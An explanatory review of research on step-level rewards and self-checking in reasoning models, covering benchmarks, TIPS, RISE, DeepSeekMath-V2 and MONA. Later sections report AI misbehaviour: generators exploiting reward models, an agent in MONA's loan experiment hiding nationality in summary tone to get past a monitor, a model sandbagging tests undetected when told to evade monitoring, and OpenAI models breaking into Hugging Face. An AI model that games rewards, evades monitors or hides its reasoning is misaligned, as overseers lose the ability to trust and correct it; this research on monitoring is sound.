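The system adds up the values of the distinct facts found so far and compresses the total to between −1 and 1 with the tanh function. The step reward is the change in this number. If the fact above is the first one the agent writes down, the reward is 0.36, of which 80% goes to the step that recorded it and 20% to the search that found it. Rewording a recorded fact adds no reward, which removes the incentive for this kind of padding.

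With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the strongest competitor. The next table shows the results when the team removed parts of the reward. Multi-hop questions require the agent to combine several facts.

| Reward | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
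| No share for the search step | 50.6 | 38.7 | 45.4 |
| Final answer only | 47.5 | 31.4 | 40.5 |

The fall from 51.2% to 40.5% probably overstates how much step rewards help in general. This agent has no access to its earlier search results and relies on the facts it wrote down, so it performs badly if it never learns to record them. Search-R1, an older system with a final-answer reward and a more conventional design, reached 43.2%. The values measure association, so a fact can receive credit for appearing often in successful attempts even if it didn't help.

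Other search systems define progress differently. STAMP credits the action that first exposed a document supporting the answer, and *EG-GRPO* (2026) also bases step credit on evidence. The overview *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes IGPO, which rewards a search for raising the model's probability of the right answer. This is similar to the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues. The overview also warns that, without controlled comparisons, reported gains may come from favourable test conditions rather than better credit assignment. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) found that the earlier step-reward methods it reviewed had not been tested on questions that take dozens of searches, where step rewards should matter most.

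These rewards don't necessarily encourage an agent to check its work. In its question for household tasks, DM-PRM instructs the decision model not to count repeated steps, or returns to a searched place without a reason, as progress. The fact-based method penalises repeated searches and gives no reward for confirming a fact the agent has already recorded. Both rules discourage needless repetition, but they could also discourage a second check that would catch a mistake.

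## 2025–2026: How well models check their own steps

Researchers have measured how often models check their work, how often those checks reach the right verdict, and how often they lead the model to correct a wrong answer. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. In the equation example, solution B goes wrong at step 3 and ends at x = 2. The model might stop there without testing the result, test it and wrongly accept it, or notice the error and fail to repair it.

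### Most checks confirm the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and the team treated the text after the first such line as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

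The next table gives averages over the five benchmarks for five of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and token counts. "Errors removed" is the net gain as a share of the wrong first answers.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
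| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |

The 2% figure understates how useful the checks are. A model whose first answer is right four times out of five has little to correct, and it often repeats the same answer, so most reflections can only confirm an answer that was already given. The gains are modest but real relative to the number of wrong first answers.

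The gains also depend heavily on difficulty. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH500, which removed two-thirds of its errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on the 2024 AIME, which removed about one error in fifty. Some of the apparent repairs on MATH500 may be misread first answers, since human reviewers found about 6% of 426 marked answers faulty.

The models also checked more often on easier problems, where they had fewer errors to fix. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per solution on MATH500 but 4.3 times on the harder 2024 AIME, and Magistral Small did so 9.3 and 3.9 times. The earlier calculation suggests that checking helps more on hard problems, where there are more errors to catch and fewer right answers to change to wrong ones.

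The study covers only what happens after a model gives a complete answer. If a model notices a mistake at step 3 and corrects it before giving its first answer, the correction counts as part of the first try. The results are therefore evidence about how models check complete answers, not about whether backtracking in the middle of a solution is useful.

Kang and colleagues also compared two open models before and after outcome-reward reinforcement learning. The training improved first answers but left later checks about as useful as before. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

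Fine-tuning on examples of reflection had a similar effect. The team made six versions of a set of long solutions, cutting them off after the first to the sixth statement of the answer, and trained small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The team suggests that the extra text exposes a model to more ways of solving a problem. In another test, the team varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. This made no consistent difference to accuracy or to the probability of fixing a wrong answer, which stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

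If most checks only confirm the first answer, a system could skip them. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer reduced token use by 29.9% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. With a small classifier that allowed more checking on selected problems, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.

### Judging given solutions and judging one's own

A model's approval of an answer is informative only if the model would have objected to a wrong one. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is PRM Necessary?* by simply prompting two reasoning models to act as verifiers on ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating first errors. DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B averaged 83.7, while the best trained PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3.

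That comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking time, because the reasoning models wrote long analyses while the PRM gave its scores in one pass. The team therefore trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for correct answers and tested it repeatedly during training. The model got better at finding errors as it got better at solving problems. On GSM8K and MATH, error detection improved sharply in the first 80 training steps, before most of the gain in problem-solving accuracy. Some of this early improvement may come from learning to give a usable verdict at all, as it did for the small models behind ThinkPRM.

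Models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts over all 3,400 ProcessBench solutions.

| Model | Right verdicts, problems it solved | Right verdicts, problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |

Harder problems probably also produce errors that are harder to find, so solving ability may not explain the whole gap. But another test also suggests that solving ability matters. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution to compare with the one it was judging, its average F1 rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper gives the second average as 63.9, which doesn't match its four individual scores.) DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse with the same help, perhaps because it already works through the problem while judging.

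A model that checks its own wrong answer is in the worst position in that table, because it has just failed to solve the problem. The team had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 judge their own solutions to a set of hard competition problems, with 64 solutions per problem. On one problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its solutions, but only two of those were right. The counts below are totals over all the problems listed for each model.

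| Model | Solutions that were right | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 18 of 768 | 33% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 107 of 896 | 35% | 21% |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 were both only somewhat more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. Wrong solutions were far more common, so they made up 97% of the solutions QwQ accepted and 82% of those DeepSeek-R1 accepted. The team chose these problems to show the method's limits, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. On the 2024 AIME, with 32 samples per problem, QwQ scored 90.0% when it picked among its own solutions and 86.7% with majority voting, a difference of one problem out of 30.

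A model's hidden states may contain more information about whether an answer is correct than its written verdicts do. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct. Using the probes to decide when the model should stop cut its token use by about a quarter without lowering accuracy. This extends the Countdown result of Andrew Lee and colleagues to ordinary mathematics. However, the probes were trained on labelled answers, and the model itself may not use the information they detect.

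### Training to solve and training to judge

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at judging its solutions. The team trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, rewarding one copy for right answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. A program supplied the labels by comparing final answers, and the team balanced the training data so that half of the answers were right.

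Both copies then judged solutions written by a different model. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve verification by a similar amount. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest gained 4.4 points from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge, so the gap may shrink with size. They acknowledge that they did not test larger models.

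The opposite direction worked better. The copies trained to judge, which received no reward for solving problems, averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. They also wrote less, with the 7-billion-parameter judge using about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the solver.

Training to solve had helped the smallest model little, so matching the solvers was not very demanding for it. With majority voting on MATH500, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

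One of the experiments comes close to measuring self-correction in the middle of a solution. The team took reasoning for 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps and asked the models to continue. The copy trained to solve problems reached the right answer only marginally more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to judge answers did clearly better than both. Learning from verdicts on whole answers helped the judge recover from wrong steps. But the mistakes came from GPT-4.1, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to notice.

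### When judging gets worse

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (RL) can damage a model's judgement. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used outcome-reward RL to train separate copies on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and agent tasks. Another copy was trained on all five at once. Each copy then judged its own solutions on four benchmarks, given either the final answer alone or the whole chain of thought.

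| Training | Final answer only | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| RL on mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| RL on programming | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| RL on science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| RL on instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| RL on agent tasks | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| RL on all five | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Models in the study that were better at solving problems tended to be better at judging from the final answer alone (a correlation of +0.63) but worse at judging from the whole chain (−0.53). Both correlations are imprecise because the study included so few models.

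The damage varied by type of task, which the averages don't show. The copy trained on mathematics got slightly better at judging its mathematics, from 91.8 to 93.8, but much worse at judging its science answers, from 73.4 to 56.2. The copy trained on everything fell from 91.8 to 86.2 in mathematics and much further on instructions, from 72.3 to 27.5.

False acceptance, the paper's explanation for the low scores on instructions, can't explain the score of 27.5. A judge may, for example, give a model credit for stating in its chain of thought that it will write exactly three bullet points, even if the output has four. But the copy trained on everything followed the instructions correctly about 93.5% of the time, so false acceptance could cause at most about 6.5 points of error. If the score is the share of right verdicts, the model must have rejected most of its correct answers or failed to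 give a usable verdict.

These scores are also hard to compare because each copy judged its own solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 56% of the 2024 AIME and the copy trained on everything solved 81%, so accepting every solution would have given them very different scores. The models saw the whole chain, but they only had to decide whether the result was right, not locate a wrong step.

Scores improve greatly after agent training in all subjects except mathematics and programming, where they were already above 90. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes the improvement to agents having to read the result of each tool call before acting again. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by training on agent tasks with the feedback removed.

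### How TIPS gets step labels from answer labels

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to improve step-checking with outcome rewards alone. Their method, TIPS, trains a model to judge solutions instead of writing them:

1. The model receives a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps.
2. It writes a chain of thought about the solution.
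3. It labels every step as right or wrong, then states whether the final answer is right.
4. It earns 1 if that last verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. The step labels don't affect the reward.
5. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, applies each response's weight to all its tokens, including the ungraded step labels.

Suppose the model judges solution B eight times. In six responses, it identifies the wrong sign at step 3 and concludes that x = 2 is wrong. In the other two, it misses the error and accepts the answer. The average reward is 0.75, so every token in the six correct responses gets a weight of +0.25, and every token in the other two gets −0.75. Training therefore makes the model more likely to catch the error at step 3, even without a label marking that step as wrong.

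With solution C, the same rule can reward a response for missing the errors. A response that spots the error in the first line and concludes that the answer must be wrong earns nothing, because x = 4 is right, while one that overlooks both errors earns 1. To get the full reward honestly, the model must label the steps as wrong and work out separately that the answer is right. Like the ORM of Uesato and colleagues, TIPS relies on such cases being rare.

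Fan and colleagues trained models on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems and tested them on ProcessBench. Training raised the F1 score of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 63.8 to 77.7. The "thinking" version, which writes longer chains of thought, rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of the 72-billion-parameter PRM. The thinking model had started below the instruction-tuned one, so part of its large gain may come from learning to carry out the task as instructed. Two doctoral-level annotators reviewed the instruction-tuned model's judgements of 60 solutions. It had found the first error in 47 of them and explained it correctly in 38.

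The same training raised the model's F1 by 13.9 points with a chain of thought, but by only 0.7 points when the model had to give its labels directly.

### How much the theory guarantees

The team also derived a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the answer is right, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. $H_b(P_e)$ is the binary entropy of the error rate $P_e$, which is small when the verdicts are usually right. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all the step labels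 are known.

If the two outcomes are equally likely before the model reasons, the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the last term is 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps still left 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, this minimum would fall to 0.23 bits.

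The bound can never exceed 1 bit, because an answer is either right or wrong. Naming the first error in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The theory explains why reasoning that leads to good verdicts must reflect the steps in some way. It doesn't guarantee that the model finds the faulty step, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

The method worked poorly on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model quickly got better at judging answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong. On agent tasks, average accuracy at finding the first wrong action rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points in the three models tested. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

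### Why the findings seem to conflict

Two of these papers report that outcome rewards improve step-checking, and two report that these rewards may not help or may do harm. The experiments differ in what they rewarded and what they tested.

| Experiment | Starting model | Rewarded task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Solving | First error in given solutions | Rose during training |
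| Fan and colleagues, control | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Solving | First error in given solutions | 63.8 to 62.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, TIPS | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Judging answers | First error in given solutions | 63.8 to 77.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models, instruction-tuned | Solving | Right or wrong, given solutions | +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Solving, five domains | Right or wrong, own chains | 83.3 to 58.1 |

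The second and third rows are the most informative pair because they share a starting model and a test. Step-checking improved by almost 14 points when training rewarded correct verdicts, but barely changed when it rewarded correct answers. Both are outcome rewards, so the training task matters more here than whether anyone labelled the steps.

The control has a weakness, however, because training to solve barely made the model a better solver. Its score rose from 53.3% to 55.8% on the 2026 AIME but fell from 36.4% to 33.3% on another competition. The result therefore can't show how a substantial improvement in solving would have affected the model's checking.

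The starting model probably explains much of the rest. A base model hasn't yet learned to reason at length and answer in a set format, and reinforcement learning on almost any mathematical task could teach it some of that. An instruction-tuned model already has these skills, so learning to solve problems should improve its judging less. Fan and colleagues ran TIPS on several starting models with the same reward and test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse at locating errors late in training, while a related model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its gains. But none of these experiments compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one when both are trained to solve problems, so this explanation remains a guess.

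### Rewarding the check itself

Developers can also reward a model for checking its own work. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust, But Verify* with a method called RISE. In each round of training, the model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a program scores each solution 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one or −1 for a missing answer box. The model then critiques some of its solutions and predicts their scores, earning a reward when a prediction matches the program's score. Both tasks update the same model at the same time, with eight problems to solve for every solution to check.

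The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RISE judged its own solutions correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a copy trained only to solve problems. Guessing at random among the three possible scores would do better than 26.8%, which suggests that the copy often didn't use the scale properly. The real gain in judgement is therefore probably smaller than the 47.7-point difference. Using the models' verdicts to help choose among four solutions was more accurate than majority voting, by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

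RISE uses no step-level verification, since the program that labels the critiques checks only final answers. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further. Its models learn from about 3,100 examples to solve, check and try again within one response. Reinforcement learning then rewards either the final result or each attempt and check separately. In the second version, a check earns a reward when its verdict on the previous attempt is right. The paper calls this process-level, but the rewards apply to whole attempts and checks rather than lines of reasoning, so a check that approves solution C would earn the reward.

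### DeepSeekMath-V2 and honest self-assessment

A mathematical proof has no final answer that a program can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

DeepSeek began by training a verifier for proofs. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learned to write an analysis followed by a score $s'$, and its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

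A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it describes don't exist. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a second judge, the meta-verifier, trained on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It rates each analysis on whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this rating raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making its proof scores less accurate.

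DeepSeek then trained a proof generator with the verifier's scores as the reward. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. The team therefore rewarded the assessment as well. The generator writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

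where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. (A response in the wrong format earns nothing.) The table shows the reward when $m=1$.

| Proof | Self-assigned score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
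| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |

A model always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and a higher one still for repairing the proof. If it finds a fatal flaw before it finishes, it can raise its reward from 0 to 0.24 by reporting the flaw, or to 1 by fixing it. Rewards based on final answers give no comparable credit for honesty, since a wrong answer scores zero whether or not the model expresses doubt.

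As the proofs improved, the remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek generated many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check those that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or passed them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

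DeepSeek tested self-checking by having the finished generator revise each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. On problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, more attempts produced better proofs. The proofs the generator scored highest were also clearly better than average. However, DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier, which it had trained the generator to agree with, so the agreement between their scores could partly reflect errors that both models miss.

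Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem, and then went through up to 16 rounds of revision. On problems it did not fully solve, the generator usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

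DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to process supervision than RISE or S2R, although it uses neither a PRM nor a label for each step. The mathematicians and the verifier score whole proofs. But the instructions call for an analysis of the key steps, and the meta-verifier penalises invented errors, so the generator is rewarded for pointing to steps that are actually wrong. This directly trains step-level self-checking, with feedback on the content of the check. DeepSeek reported no results for a copy trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much of the success came from that reward and how much from the better verifier.

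## 2022–2026: The safety case for rewarding the process

Some researchers want to supervise reasoning because they think it makes AI systems safer, whereas DeepSeek rewarded honest self-assessment mainly to get better proofs. The safety argument goes back to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for scientific literature reviews. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. then applied similar reasoning to written solutions. The combined argument is that people can endorse each step, that feedback on steps exposes errors a right answer would hide, and that a model has less incentive to exploit a flawed measure of success.

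### Trusting the method instead of the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems by understanding how they work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before they had seen it do so, because they understood its parts and the deployment plan. A process-based system divides a long task into short ones that a person can understand, and learns each from human examples or feedback. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, it might search for studies, check the design of each one, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. An outcome-based system instead adjusts all its parts together to raise a single final score.

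The essay gives two reasons to reward the process rather than the outcome. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. Second, even when outcomes are available, a score based on them only approximates what people want. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that a capable system would eventually find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task well.

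They called process supervision "safety by construction", as long as someone understands the role of every component. They expected this condition to be hard to maintain, because a developer can almost always improve a score by tuning all the components against it, and the components then stop doing the separate jobs they were designed for.

Lightman and colleagues cited the essay when they argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. They also cited DeepMind's finding that feedback on each step makes models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning, although DeepMind's ORM had achieved much of the same reduction with answer labels alone.

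Whether people endorse the steps depends on where the labels come from. People judged the steps in PRM800K, but MATH-SHEPHERD labelled steps without human judgment, based on whether completions sampled from them reached the correct answer. A misleading step can therefore get a good label if it tends to lead to the correct answer. By Stuhlmüller and Byun's definition, such labels are closer to outcome supervision at shorter intervals.

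### A negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by choosing a safer method. Competition makes them reluctant to accept that loss. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", because their PRM selected right answers more often than their ORM did. If a safer method also works better, developers have a commercial reason to adopt it.

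The experiments support this claim only as it applies to performance, and only for reward models that choose among finished solutions, almost all of them in mathematics. The team didn't measure safety or train a generator on the step scores. It acknowledged that the result might not extend beyond mathematics.

A full test would train two copies of a generator, one on step rewards and the other on answer rewards, then compare their accuracy and how often each exploits flaws in its reward. Later training experiments suggest the tax isn't reliably negative for generators. DeepSeek concluded that PRMs weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and several generators learned to exploit their PRM's scores.

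### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Supervising a model's written steps makes it safer only if those steps are related to how it reaches its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) uses two measures to test this relationship during outcome-reward RL.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens, then

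$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model writes solution A from the equation example and answers x = 4. The table shows two ways its confidence in that answer could develop, with the divergence measured in bits.

| | First three-quarters of the chain | Last quarter | CIR |
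|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the reasoning | 10% | 95% | 0.47 |
| The model had settled on 4 in advance | 90% | 95% | 0.005 |

The text is identical in both cases, and every step is correct.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing. A low score is therefore a clear sign that the reasoning is too vague to check.

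The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems that a program can grade. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In one task, the model got better at applying a series of operations to a matrix while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate matrices.

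Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on such tasks, so they trained more copies to answer directly. These copies did about 5 points better on average than the copies that reasoned on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points worse on tasks where at least one measure was high.

The team then tried to repair the reasoning on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger example sets.

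Another remedy needs no examples. It adds either measure to the reward for the answer, for instance

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the reasoning improved on both measures and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its chain of thought, but the gains remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question before scoring.

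These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, on tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model could already partly solve. On harder problems, a model may be unable to answer without writing its reasoning down. When Wei and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with dots in 2022, their models lost the benefit of a chain of thought, so the text itself was clearly helping. The small-model results show that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee meaningful reasoning, but they don't establish that chains of thought usually make no difference to the answer.

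Ordinary step labels wouldn't solve the problem either. A labeller or PRM scores whether each line is correct, but the text doesn't show whether the generator used that line to reach its answer. A generator trained on step scores could learn to write a flawless derivation for an answer it had already chosen.

### Grading the reasoning and monitoring it

Developers also read chains of thought to find out what their models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*). Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative, as Korbak and Carroll warn in an OpenAI post on whether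 models can control their chains of thought.

A reward for correct steps seems less dangerous, because a model already earns it by reasoning soundly and writing down what it is doing. The risk arises when the model's actual method would score badly if written down. Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that the answer to the equation is 4. Because a PRM scores only the text, writing out solution A would earn more than reporting that it recalled the answer. The same applies to a model that exploits a flaw in the answer check.

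Penalising wrong steps could also discourage a model from writing down guesses, doubts and false starts, which are often what a person monitoring it most needs to see. Cheng et al. and Setlur et al. trained generators on step scores, but they measured accuracy, not whether the chains stayed informative, so the size of this risk is unknown. I expect it to be similar in kind to the risk from penalising suspicious-looking thoughts, but smaller, because a step at least has to be correct to score well.

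Korbak and Carroll describe a standing commitment by OpenAI not to train the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models directly. Read literally, this would rule out rewards for correct steps, rewards for acceptable-looking steps, and the added rewards that Yu and colleagues propose. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had recommended rewarding the chain of thought directly and called that the safer choice.

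The commitment is also evidence against the popular explanation of self-checking, at least for OpenAI's recent models. If the company has kept it, those models didn't learn to check themselves from scores on the steps in their chains of thought. But the commitment doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, and it doesn't rule out indirect pressure on the chain of thought, because rewarding the final answer also changes the reasoning before it.

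A developer could instead grade the steps in the solution shown to the user, but not the private reasoning. This would protect the chain of thought from direct training pressure, but part of the original safety argument would no longer apply, because the graded steps would not be the process that produced the answer.

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. The company calls preserving its ability to monitor chains of thought a core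 goal, but also wants auditing methods that don't rely on them.

### MONA: from reasoning steps to actions

Agents make the safety problem harder, because an early action can affect how people evaluate a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, extended process supervision to actions with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

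$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big],$$

the reward for the action itself plus the expected rewards for everything that follows. The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can reduce the weight of distant rewards. MONA instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward three steps later.

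The researchers tested the method on artificial loan applications, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The agent summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The agent received a reward of 1 if its decision matched the recorded one and −1 if it didn't.

The team had deliberately biased the records. All Welsh applicants were accepted and all English ones rejected, while a rule based on income and expenses matched the records only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

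$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4,$$

while one that used it could reach 1.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed only her nationality to English. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

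Both agents received the same rewards for the same behaviour. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the summary with the success of the later decision. This is strong evidence that step rewards are not safe by construction, because the monitor's penalty was a step reward and the agent given ordinary training found a way around it. Farquhar and colleagues write that ordinary training with process supervision favours a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward.

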